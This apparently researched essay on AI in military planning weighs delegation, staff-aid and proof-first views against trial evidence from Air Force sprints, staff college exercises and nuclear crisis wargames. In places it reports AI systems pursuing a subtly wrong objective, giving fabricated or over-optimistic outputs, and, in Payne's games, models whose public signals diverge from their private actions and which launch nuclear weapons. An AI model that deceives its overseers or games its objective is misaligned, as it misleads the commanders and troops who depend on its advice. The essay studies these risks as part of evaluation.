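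Lacey would still leave the decision to start a war to people, though he wants defences that can respond to an attack without waiting for permission. Officers would also need to understand war better than any previous generation, because the intent they write would run to tens of thousands of pages. It would have to spell out the moral limits that earlier war plans could leave to a human commander's conscience. Teams of people and AI would draft it and test it in thousands of simulations.

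A brigade commander today writes an intent of three to five sentences, which works because subordinates share the commander's training and can fill in the gaps. Lacey's version would run to 20,000 pages because he doesn't trust the machine to fill in the gaps properly, and he says it would really be the war plan. A commander who signs that many pages drafted with AI has probably read only some of them. Keeping a human in control is therefore still a problem in Lacey's scheme, though much of it moves to the years before the war.

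The essay is weakest where Lacey argues that it would make little difference if AGI arrived late or never, because war is always a matter of "mathematical attrition" and the US military has plenty of data for training specialised systems. His reason for removing people was that the machines would be at least as good as them at every kind of thinking, and a narrower system that is good at attrition might not meet that standard. Lacey also concedes that even AGI may prove brittle and collapse when it meets something outside its training data. If that happened in the first minutes of a war, a side with nobody on the loop might not notice the failure.

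The argument is also much stronger for cyber operations, missile defence and drone warfare, where seconds can plausibly decide the outcome. In the river crossing, producing a plan in seconds instead of hours is of limited use if the trucks carrying the bridging equipment won't arrive until morning.

### What three saved hours are worth

The one-third, two-thirds rule gives a way to test the decision-advantage argument at the level of a brigade. Suppose 24 hours are available. A brigade that follows the rule plans for 8 hours and leaves 16 to its battalions. If AI lets it finish in 5, the battalions get 19. Assuming that battalions and companies apply the rule in turn, the time passed down the chain is as follows:

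| Time passed to | Brigade plans in 8 hours | Brigade plans in 5 hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalions | 16 h | 19 h | 3 h |
| Companies | 10 h 40 min | 12 h 40 min | 2 h |
| Platoons | 7 h 7 min | 8 h 27 min | 1 h 20 min |

An extra 80 minutes could give a platoon leader time to rehearse in daylight. This benefit doesn't depend on AGI or on battles that last microseconds.

Whether faster planning gives battalions more time depends on the quality of the plan. Suppose the order contains a serious mistake, a battalion finds it five hours after receiving the order, and the brigade takes four more hours to issue a correction. If the battalions then have to start again, they have lost nine hours and have 10 left, six fewer than a slower but sound plan would have given them.

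Slow plans contain mistakes too. If p is the chance of such a mistake in the fast plan and q the chance in the slow one, the battalions get an average of 19 − 9p hours with the fast plan and 16 − 9q with the slow one. The fast plan gives them more time on average as long as p − q is less than 1/3. For example, if one slow plan in ten has a serious mistake, fast plans could go wrong up to about 43% of the time and still give the battalions at least as much time on average.

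The calculation counts only the mistakes that somebody finds in time, so it leaves less room for sloppy planning than it seems to. If nobody notices until the boats are in the water that the artillery will stop firing too early, the mistake will cause casualties, and extra preparation for the wrong plan won't help much. The three hours are a clear gain only if the fast plan is no worse in the ways that people fail to catch. Experiments are needed to test whether AI-assisted plans meet that condition.

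The three hours may also not be saved at all. One reason is that drafting may not be the slow part. James Moorhouse, who designs wargames in Australia, argues in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that building the game usually took less time than agreeing the problem with the sponsor, getting the right people into the room, obtaining approvals and waiting for somebody to act on the report. A brigade headquarters probably has the same problem in a milder form. If 3 of its 8 hours go on briefings and the commander's deliberation, even instant drafting can't get the total below 3 hours, and finishing in 5 means cutting the remaining work from 5 hours to 2.

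Planning faster also doesn't make information arrive sooner. If the engineers can't inspect a bridge until hour seven, a brigade that finishes its plan at hour five has to assume that the bridge will bear a tank, while a slower brigade would know. The chess comparison leaves this out, since both chess players see the whole board and every move takes effect at once. Scale AI's answer is a "living plan" that AI agents revise as reports come in, which the company describes as a future capability. But each revision can undo some of the preparation that subordinates have already done.

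Finally, decision advantage is relative, so if both sides adopt similar tools at a similar rate, both plan faster and neither gains much of an edge. Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that this is a reason to hurry, since a side that abstained would fall behind. It is a weaker reason to stop checking plans, because acting quickly on bad plans does not obviously make an opponent more dangerous.

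### Staff aid: people check the work and own it

Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie make the most detailed case for AI as a staff aid in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. All three served on the staff of a brigade that used AI tools throughout a large training exercise in Louisiana. Their argument has these steps:

1. Army doctrine makes the commander responsible for the conceptual part of planning, such as framing the problem, choosing the decisive operation and accepting risk. The staff does the supporting labour.
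2. AI saves the most time on the clerical part of that labour.
3. Its output can be polished and wrong at the same time, so trained people have to check it.
4. Nobody can delegate command responsibility to a machine.
5. Therefore AI should support the staff, and people should form the concept, make the decisions and sign the order.

The captains would use AI to pull tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, prepare first drafts for mission analysis, and keep timelines and tables consistent whenever the plan changes. They were most enthusiastic about using it to turn an officer's spoken description of the plan into a properly formatted order, because the tactical idea stays the officer's own. They also used it to generate awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through 30 minutes early.

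They did not let the AI write courses of action, which the plans officer worked out by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer. The captains want each unit to write such limits into its standing procedures before the pressure of real operations tests them. They think a brigade that adopts AI without version control and named checkers is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it.

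Other supporters of the staff-aid view set different limits on AI. Amar Marathe manages COA-GPT, which is built to generate and compare COAs. "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI", Marathe said in the Army Research Laboratory announcement, which describes the software as a way to make planners faster and more effective. Marathe also said that communicating intent to machines, across a scattered team of soldiers and systems, is a major scientific hurdle. If Marathe is right, this is a problem for supporters of delegation, because stating the intent is the main job they leave to the commander.

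Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind a series of planning experiments, also belongs here, but more tentatively. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), he said that none of the tools his team had tested was ready for operational use or could replace human planners on its own. In his team's framework, generating COAs is only one of the 13 steps to an executable plan. But software could eventually take on the other 12, and Ohlund expects the tools to become components of a larger command system. Major General Robert Claude likewise told Breaking Defense (2025) that a human would have to check the viability of plans "for the foreseeable future".

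Ohlund and Claude mostly describe the limits of current software, so better software would weaken their case. Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, explains why the captains' point about responsibility would still hold. A commander can take a failed agent off a mission, but the agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. The commander therefore also bears the share of the blame that a human subordinate would normally carry. Agents can also fail together in a way that soldiers don't, because thousands of them may be copies of the same model with the same hidden flaw.

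Nichols fits the staff-aid view only in part. He thinks officers should command agents as subordinates, not treat them as tools, and that agents should carry out the commander's intent even when cut off. This is close to Lacey's picture, but he differs from Lacey in how much he would hand over and how soon. He proposes small pilot units in which ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology, run everything else through agents. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. His own experience comes from a hobby, running agents that search for underpriced computer hardware, and he admits that it doesn't carry over to combat.

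Gallitelli also draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, to argue for keeping AI in a supporting role. Counting forces leaves out courage and the will to fight. The enemy reacts, so nobody can predict the effects of an action with certainty. Much of the information that reaches a commander is wrong. Gallitelli concludes that mathematics can't capture war and that human judgement remains indispensable, which is nearly the opposite of Lacey's claim about attrition. He still fully accepts the need to act before the enemy does.

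However, Clausewitz's points also apply to human planners, who misjudge morale, fail to foresee the enemy's reaction and believe false reports. The points support modesty about every plan, but they favour human control only if people handle this kind of uncertainty better than software does. That may well be true today, though it is a claim about performance that Clausewitz's work cannot settle.

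The biggest practical problem for the staff-aid view is the time checking takes. If AI drafts in minutes what takes hours to verify, the staff must either lose much of the time saved or check less carefully. It is also easy to count the same hours twice. The captains value AI mainly because it gives the commander and staff more time to think. In the 24-hour example, the brigade can use the three saved hours for thinking or pass them to its battalions, but it can't do both. Thinking may well be the better use, since it could improve the plan, but then the table above no longer describes the benefit.

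### Proof first: no high-stakes role without tests and rules

Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways worry about what happens before the commander sees any options. The argument of Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, is roughly this:

1. A system that selects information and ranks options shapes the decision before a person takes part in it.
2. Such a system can go wrong because an enemy has tampered with it, because it pursues a slightly wrong objective, or because its users trust it too much.
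3. Under time pressure, people find it hard to verify what the system recommends.
4. Current US rules and testing do not deal with this adequately.
5. Therefore the Pentagon should introduce safeguards now, before these systems spread further and become more capable.

One of their examples of a slightly wrong objective is a system that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Another is a system that was rewarded in training for following doctrine and then does badly against an enemy who fights irregularly. Both failures can happen without an attack on the system or an obvious malfunction, and the output could look reasonable.

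If software generated 20 COAs for the river crossing and showed the commander the three it ranked highest, the commander could pick any of those but couldn't pick the fourth without knowing it existed. A defender of AI planning could object that human staffs also bring the commander only a few COAs. This is a fair objection, so the first premise is not enough by itself. The case for special treatment has to rest on the difficulty of verification. A commander can ask a staff officer why an option was dropped, and several officers are less likely to share one blind spot than several copies of a model.

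Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not call for a ban or a pause. They grant that these systems can give a decisive military advantage. Their main concern is targeting, but they explicitly include software that ranks COAs. They want a named individual to be accountable for each engagement in which AI recommends targets or lethal force, more research on reliability and security, standards for what the Pentagon buys, and better training for users. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. But they also say that time pressure and overtrust erode the attention this review requires, so much of the protection would have to come from the other safeguards.

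Rosen and Anderson-Samways disagree with Scale AI, the vendor, about one safeguard. They want systems to keep a readable record of their reasoning so that people can audit it. Scale AI is more sceptical. It warns against relying on such records, because a convincing rationale can hide manipulation or error, and would rather rely on tests of what the system does. The two proposals are compatible, since Rosen and Anderson-Samways also ask for more testing and want the records to be faithful.

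Matlin (2026), in *Position*, takes the strictest view, arguing that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin is concerned with open-ended strategic games, in which a model's text can determine both what a player attempts and what happens next in the simulated world. If a model plays a government that issues a threat, and a model also decides that the other side backs down, both the threat and its outcome reflect the habits of language models. Matlin thinks ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in such settings, and that for now the proper use of these games is to stress-test AI agents. Since a safety case would need kinds of evidence that hardly anyone collects yet, the condition probably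 amounts to a temporary ban on consequential use.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play matrix wargames as experts do. In these games, players argue over what each side would do and what would follow. The claim is narrower than a rejection of AI planning, though it could easily be mistaken for one. Cohen's premises are that serious matrix games exist to study how humans decide, and that language models lack the features that make human decisions human. A model has no grudge against the facilitator and no stake in survival, and it does not forget things as people do. It also has wider knowledge than any real policymaker can draw on, which Cohen counts as another flaw in a player.

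None of this applies to software that drafts an order or calculates a route. Cohen also makes an exception for a world where language models replace people in making strategic decisions. That exception is more important than it may seem, because if Lacey is right about the future, a human player would be unrealistic in some games. "Ever" is also a strong word, since some of the differences may be fixable. For instance, a designer could restrict a model to what a particular minister would know.

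The main objection to the proof-first view is that waiting carries risks too. Nobody has proved that the plans of an exhausted, unaided staff are safe either, and units that never use the tools don't learn how they fail. Scale AI proposes to field systems with limits now and improve the methods of evaluation in parallel. How reasonable that is depends on the use. The proof-first argument is much more persuasive for a nuclear crisis, where a bad recommendation could do irreversible harm, than for the first draft of a timetable, where a mistake wastes an hour of somebody's time.

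### Six questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is over six questions, most of which evidence could at least partly answer. The answers may differ between a theatre headquarters that has months to plan and a brigade that has only a day.

1. Are AI-assisted plans as good as staff plans? Delegation needs them to be at least as good without much correction, including in the errors that come to light only in battle. If they are good once a competent staff has corrected them, that favours the staff-aid view. Plans that look better than they are would support the demand for proof first.
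2. Do AI players in wargames behave like real opponents? If so, software could test thousands of plans against a believable enemy, and delegation becomes much more plausible. If they find some flaws but miss others, Moorhouse's approach looks sensible, with many cheap AI runs followed by a few human games on the branches that matter. If they are consistently unrealistic, Matlin is right to keep their results out of planning.
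3. How easily can an adversary deceive a planning system? Delegation is defensible if software is no easier to fool than a staff. The staff-aid view can tolerate more deception, provided that people notice it when they check the sources. Cheap deception that leaves a normal-looking plan would be the best argument for waiting.
4. Does the model itself mislead the staff? Honest mistakes are compatible with the staff-aid view, because checking can catch them. A model that sometimes creates a false belief in pursuit of a goal is a harder problem, since its explanations may be part of the deception, and this would favour proof first. Delegation requires that models do so very rarely, or that other safeguards catch them when they do.
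5. How much can human red-teaming catch? The staff-aid view has the most at stake here, because it relies on people finding what is wrong in the time they have. If they usually can, it is probably the best of the three positions. If they can't, the choice is between software good enough to need little review and keeping it away from important decisions.
6. Does the commander still decide? Supporters of delegation, apart from Lacey, think that setting the intent and choosing among machine-made options is real control. The captains' practice suggests that a commander needs to have helped build the plan. If even attentive commanders mostly approve whatever the system ranks first, then Rosen and Anderson-Samways are right that a human signature is not much of a safeguard.

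## Are AI-assisted plans as good as staff plans?

In trials so far, AI tools have drafted plans much faster than people, but the results on quality have been much less consistent. In one Air Force experiment, the best tool made far fewer errors than the human planners, while in an earlier one, some of the AI plans would have failed because of the weather. Most trials were small, and the organisers usually judged the results themselves. None showed whether a force with an AI-assisted plan is more likely to win.

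### The Air Force's planning sprints

The most striking numbers come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In each, software teams build tools for one part of battle management (directing aircraft and other forces during an operation), and the Air Force compares the results with those of crews working unaided. A course of action (COA) in DASH is much smaller than a brigade's plan. It might specify which bomber should attack a target, by which route, and with what refuelling and jamming support.

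Six companies and one Air Force team brought tools to DASH-3 in September 2025, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included routine ones, such as planning an airstrike, and unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action (COAs), and 48% of their COAs were viable and tactically valid. The tools could generate COAs in under a minute. The Air Force called them "up to 90% faster", and 97% of the best tool's COAs were valid.

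The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% covers the human planners as a group. Henley reports neither the other tools' scores nor the number of plans. Picking the best tool after the test tends to inflate its score, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. Suppose seven tools were no better than the humans, each with a 48% chance of getting a plan right, and each wrote 20 plans. The best of the seven would still score about 63% on average. Luck alone is very unlikely to produce 97%, so the best tool probably beat these particular planners. But the typical tool may have been a good deal worse than the best one.

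The professionals got half of their plans wrong, which is also odd. Colonel Ohlund, whose team ran the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several reasons. The Air Force deliberately took the participants outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace, and most of them knew only air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to work with unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure.

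People and software received the same briefing pack of about 20 pages, including tables of missile and jammer performance. Unlike the best tools, people under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of it. That advantage would matter in war too, when staffs face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read. However, the company with the 97% score had first prepared the pack for its software by standardising the data, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written passages. The score therefore reflects an unknown amount of human work as well as the tool, and the time of under a minute presumably excludes that work. The preparation would be worthwhile if a headquarters used the same tables for weeks, but much less so if the important data changed every hour.

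Speeding up COA generation also has a limited effect on total planning time, because COA generation is only one of Ohlund's 13 steps. If all the steps took equally long, making this one instantaneous would shorten the whole process by about 8%.

The results of DASH-2, held a few months earlier, were less favorable to AI. Participants had to "match effectors", or choose the best available weapon system for each target. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Claude said that people had produced three COAs in about 16 minutes and the AI tools ten in roughly eight seconds. But some of the AI's COAs were not fully viable, and the errors were subtle. One example, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, was a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Claude blamed the schedule,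 which gave developers two weeks to write their software.

The U.S. Air Force's press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was much more positive, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true, because people make errors too. The release also mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and would have been valid more than 90% of the time after a single change to the algorithm. This is an encouraging sign that developers can fix faults quickly once someone has found them.

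Errors are harder to find when the software produces many options. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, about 90 options for each problem would be invalid. An officer who spent one minute on each option would need five hours to check all the options for one problem, while people had been solving each problem in about 15 minutes. In practice the officer would look only at the few options that the software ranked highest, so the quality of the ranking would matter more than the average validity of the options.

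The tools may have improved between DASH-2 and DASH-3, but the task had changed, and DASH-3 was a poor test of the fault that Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced it by hand, with cards announcing effects such as a closed airfield. A tool that ignored the effect of cloud on an infrared seeker might well have passed. The Air Force built weather into a later, larger experiment, along with stronger threats and air base closures, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025).

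The results of the first experiment, DASH-1, fell between those of the other two. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force reported three times as many valid solutions with AI help, and a machine error rate about the same as the human one. The three sprints make it fairly likely that a well-prepared tool can at least match a hurried crew on small, well-specified air problems. Planning a brigade's river crossing is a very different task, because much of the work is deciding what the problem is.

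### Mission analysis

The Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, directly compared the two approaches at this earlier stage of planning. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes how 14 students analysed a mission by the standard method, with minimal AI support, while two others built AI agents to do the same analysis. One agent drew up the tasks, constraints, assumptions and risks. Another studied the enemy and the terrain. A third combined their work into a problem statement and a mission statement, and a fourth made the slides.

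The 14 students took about five hours, or 70 person-hours. The pair using AI agents took two hours, or 4 person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents. The comparison slightly overstates the AI team's advantage, because Weist and Kepley list rehearsal time only for the larger group. By the end of the morning, all 14 officers in the larger group had also worked through the problem, and a staff needs that shared understanding when the plan starts to go wrong. A unit that adopted the AI method could regain some of that understanding by having the other 12 officers check the agents' work.

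Weist and Kepley rated the AI team's briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% excluding slides that depended on graphics. They rated the section on enemy and terrain at only 30%, because the agents could describe a map but not draw one. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, from early 2025, so this is probably the easiest limitation for newer software to remove.

A more lasting problem is that the rating scale treats the students' briefing as the correct answer, since a score of 100% means an exact match with it. Weist and Kepley thought that the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but on a strict reading of the scale, any such improvement would lower the score. The scale also wouldn't penalize a mistake that both teams made. Weist and Kepley name no independent judges.

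A high percentage can also hide a serious omission. The AI briefing left out some elements, such as risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley traced these omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions. In the river example, a briefing could match nine-tenths of the staff's version and still fail to warn the commander about a counterattack when half of the brigade is across. The slide-making agent could not have detected such an omission, because it received only the other agents' output, not the original order.

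*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) examined how officers use a language model when its use is optional. A small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a model during four planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year. Surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that they used it mostly early in planning, especially in mission analysis. Those who kept using it later reported better answers, perhaps because they had become more skilled, or perhaps because those who got bad answers had stopped using it. Many participants struggled to get anything useful from the model, and in small groups they often asked one another instead.

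Students also turned to the model more when working outside their own specialism. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply planner. Officers working in their own field often found that they already knew what the model produced. Turning to a general-purpose tool for unfamiliar work is sensible, but it means people rely on the tool most where they are least able to spot its mistakes. Chapa and Cantu did not measure whether the model improved the plans, and the college did not judge success by the plans' quality.

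### The 36% claim

An independent test supposedly found that AI agents cut the time for mission analysis by 36%. *Media Monitor*, which has the fullest account, reports that a "leading defense research organization" compared planning teams with control groups, and that the faster teams' work was at least as good. That would be a stronger design than most of the trials here, but the account doesn't name the organisation or give the number of teams, the task or the method of judging quality.

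The 36% figure traces back to Scale AI, which sells the software. The company's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's website, advertises the eBook that *Media Monitor* summarises, and it doesn't name a tester either. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition*, a July 2026 paper, promises "operational evidence" in later papers. Until someone publishes the study, the only support for the figure is the vendor's own claim. It is also unclear whether the teams in the test used Thunderforge. The advertisement mentions Thunderforge as a source of "real-world results", but *Media Monitor* attributes the 36% only to "planning teams".

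The claim is also broader in the advertising. *Media Monitor* applies the 36% to mission analysis, while the sponsored page applies it to all "strategic and operational planning time". If a brigade spends 5 of its 16 planning hours on mission analysis, cutting that by 36% would save 1.8 hours, or about 11% of the total, which is useful but not transformative. The narrower claim is quite believable, since the two students at the staff college saved 60%.

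### Writing orders and playing more turns

The best evidence from something like field conditions comes from the 101st Airborne brigade whose captains argue for AI as a staff aid. In their Modern War Institute article, they report that the staff wrote three complete brigade orders during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, each in roughly 23 hours. They say this complied with the one-third, two-thirds rule, which implies at least 69 hours between receiving each mission and carrying it out. They also say most brigades are significantly slower under such pressure, but give no figures for comparison.

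Some of the individual timings are more informative. Within an hour of receiving its own mission, the brigade sent its battalions a warning order, which tells them what is coming so they can start preparing. Later the plans officer spent 20 minutes talking through the scheme of manoeuvre, and half an hour after that the staff had a first draft of the order in the correct format. A person would need much longer to type and format such a document, so the software almost certainly saved time here.

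In the drafts, the captains found wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, and invented names for control measures, the lines and points on a map that coordinate movement. Some calculated travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. In the river example, the helicopters needed 40 minutes' warning, so an error of that size could bring them to the bridgehead after the enemy's tanks. According to the captains, the section chiefs caught the errors because they treated the AI's output as unchecked. The captains could not tell how many errors the chiefs missed, because they had no independent check and no second brigade working without AI for comparison.

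The Command and General Staff College tested AI on the next stage, COA analysis, on 12 November 2025. Thirty-two students in two groups planned a campaign in the Indo-Pacific and then wargamed it. They entered each move in a table, and an AI agent worked out the result, including losses, new positions and fuel stocks. Williams, Joyce and colleagues report in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* nine full turns in under three hours, while groups using traditional methods completed one or two.

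The size of the speed gain is somewhat uncertain. The nine turns seem to be a total for both groups. If the groups played separately, each completed four or five, which is still at least twice the usual number. The official Army account, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), compares the nine turns, played in three hours, with an average of about two in a whole exercise day.

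Williams, Joyce and colleagues go further and suggest that nine AI turns were worth 900 ordinary ones, because the agent ran hundreds of random variations within each turn. This is a stretch. Repeating a battle many times with the same player decisions shows how much depends on luck, but not what would happen if the enemy attacked somewhere else, which is a large part of the reason for playing another turn.

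In the sixth turn of the game, the agent pointed out a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students responsible for supply had not noticed. Software is well suited to this task, because finding the shortage only required keeping a running total of consumption figures already in the data. Williams, Joyce and colleagues also report that the students with AI identified 40% more risks and branches than the other groups. But a group that plays several times as many turns should find more of both, even if each turn is a little worse.

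The students had to correct the agent repeatedly. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once, and some of its loss estimates were too optimistic. Without correction, at least these two errors would have made the plan look safer than it was. Students checked each result in a huddle of 60 to 90 seconds, but the agent's reports ran to 800 to 1,200 words, which take most people three minutes or more to read. They may have read the reports before the huddle, since a turn lasted 15 to 25 minutes, but a tired staff might skip that reading.

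Senior observers judged the students' final plans comparable to those of an experienced theatre headquarters. The account omits the observers' names and whether they knew which groups had used AI. Instructors who ran the event and students who built the agent helped write it.

### When good-looking advice doesn't help

Several of these trials depended on people to catch the software's mistakes. Two other pieces of evidence suggest that a recommendation that looks sensible can fail to help a team, or can make its results worse.

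*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using its AI system, Scale AI's Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked valid but needed resources the team didn't have. The players noticed this only after 30 minutes of play, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay". According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

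Earlier that month, in a separate exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack, students wrote policy proposals that never mentioned Taiwan. The scenario didn't mention it either, and the AI failed to raise it, but a human facilitator did. Wilcox and Metcalf see this as evidence that language models are inherently unable to come up with something for which they have no precedent. That conclusion seems far too strong, because the students missed Taiwan too, and one omission by a 2024 model cannot establish what every later model is unable to do. A narrower reading, which also fits the fuel shortage, is that the AI found a problem implicit in the data it had but missed one that was outside the material.

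Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, which is fair. No team received the same flawed plan from a human staff officer, so it is impossible to say how much of the players' stubbornness came from trusting a machine. People also get attached to the first plan they see when a colleague wrote it.

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-controlled experiment, which was run at the simulation company CAE with the involvement of the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Ten people guarded a simulated site by sending a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units to deal with threats. Each person played four ten-minute rounds, one quiet and one busy with an AI assistant that suggested the next step, and one of each without it. Because everyone played all four, differences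 in ability between people could not explain the result.

| Busy rounds (14 threats) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 42% | 41% |

In the busy rounds, participants with the assistant investigated about nine of the 14 threats, compared with about 12 for those without it. They resolved almost the same number either way. Eye-tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text, which left less time to watch the site and may explain why they investigated fewer threats. The researchers thought most of the assistant's suggestions were credible, but the suggestions didn't help people who were too busy to use them. The assistant also made things up. When a participant asked whether it could send more armed units, it said yes, although the site had only one.

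The participants were CAE employees with no military experience, and the task was simple enough that they may not have needed advice. The assistant had a crude interface and no data on where the units were, so a better version might well have helped. The experiment is also closer to running a guardroom than planning a brigade attack, and a staff with 16 hours can read a page of text without missing a threat. The result is still a useful warning for battle management, where DASH scored the plans, while Price and colleagues scored what people achieved.

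### What the trials measured, step by step

The evidence is uneven across the seven steps of the Army's planning process:

| Step | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Brigade's warning order within an hour | One unit's own account |
| Mission analysis | Staff college comparison, 14 students against two with agents | One team on each side, no named judges |
| COA development | DASH-3 validity scores | Small air problems, data prepared in advance |
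| COA analysis | Staff college wargame | AI too kind to its own side until corrected |
| COA comparison and approval | None of the trials tested these | |
| Orders production | Brigade's three orders | No comparison group |

For a ground staff, the case for AI is strongest in mission analysis and orders production, partly because AI is fast and partly because officers can check much of the work against a document. For example, they can compare a list of tasks with the division's order, or a draft order with the transcript of what the planner said. The evidence for using AI is much weaker for the parts of mission analysis that are harder to check, such as predicting the enemy's likely plan.

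COA development has the most impressive numbers but no such document to check against. DASH measured whether a plan was viable and tactically valid, meaning roughly that the force could carry it out and that it made tactical sense. A plan can meet both criteria and still be what the enemy expects. The brigade captains chose not to use AI for this step, so their success is not evidence that AI would do it well.

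The other measures have similar gaps. Neither speed nor correct formatting measures a plan's quality. Expert ratings come closer, but good writing can impress experts, particularly if they have not tried to defeat the plan. Even COA-GPT's scores, which came from simulated combat, were earned against an enemy that hardly reacted.

The brigade at Fort Polk had a chance to test its plans against a thinking enemy, because the training centre keeps a resident unit to fight visiting brigades. The captains don't report how the plans fared. One brigade's results would have been weak evidence of the plans' quality anyway, since victory also depends on the troops, the ground and luck.

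Comparing AI-assisted plans with staff plans properly would take many wargames. Suppose that AI raised a staff's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, a gain most commanders would welcome. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 390 games with AI and another 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI raised the chance of winning to 80%, about 40 games with AI and 40 without it would be enough. A staff college might manage the smaller trial over a few years, ideally with an enemy team that didn't know which plans had come from AI, but it could hardly manage the larger one with human players. Software could play hundreds of games in a night, but the results would be informative only if its simulated enemy fought roughly as a real one would.

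## Do AI players in wargames behave like real opponents?

There is little evidence that AI players in wargames behave like real opponents. In published experiments, the same language model almost never recommended nuclear weapons in one setting but launched them in nearly every run in another. The rules of the game, the deadline and the wording of the prompt probably explain much of the difference. AI players can still help a staff find ways its plan might fail, because the staff can check each one. They are much less reliable for estimating how often the plan would succeed or predicting what a particular foreign leader would do.

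### What armed forces want from AI players

Good human red cells are scarce because few officers know an adversary well. Software can replay a battle as often as the staff wants, and it is available even when a brigade's intelligence officer is off duty.

The US Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November 2026 that the tools for exploring friendly courses of action "apply equally well" to the enemy's (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). A year earlier, the Air Force had asked companies for AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a game and play against each other, against people or alongside them. Both sides would then share the tool's blind spots, as in the South Korean planning design.

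Niewood was more tentative about personas, meaning AI characters that decide as a particular kind of commander would. He said they might help represent the fog of war, including on the American side. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, suggested that simulating more complex decision-making would be especially useful when modeling China, which has not fought a major regional war recently, and Niewood agreed. But a Chinese persona is hard to check for the same reason, because a designer can build one from speeches, doctrine and exercises but has no recent campaign to compare it with.

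The Marine Corps is trying out a different kind of AI opponent in its "Mindgame" tournament (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). Service members, government civilians and contractors play online against an AI adversary in games involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The company Strategy Robot built the adversary with techniques from computational game theory. The only language model Harper mentions is in a tool that helps players review their games afterwards.

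The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no final results yet. The results will show whether the AI can beat these players, but not whether it fights as a Chinese or Russian commander would. A chess program, for example, can beat every human without playing like any of them. An unrealistically strong opponent may even be better for testing a plan, since it will find more of the plan's weaknesses, but it is less useful for estimating what the real enemy will do at the start of a war.

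### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed public test so far of AI players in a crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

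Every turn had three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at judging both. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move and stated its confidence. In the decision phase, it chose a public signal (what it announced it would do) and a private action (what it did), which did not have to match.

Both players moved at the same time, so each had to guess what the other would do. Nuclear moves also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, in which the software replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps more severe. Only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

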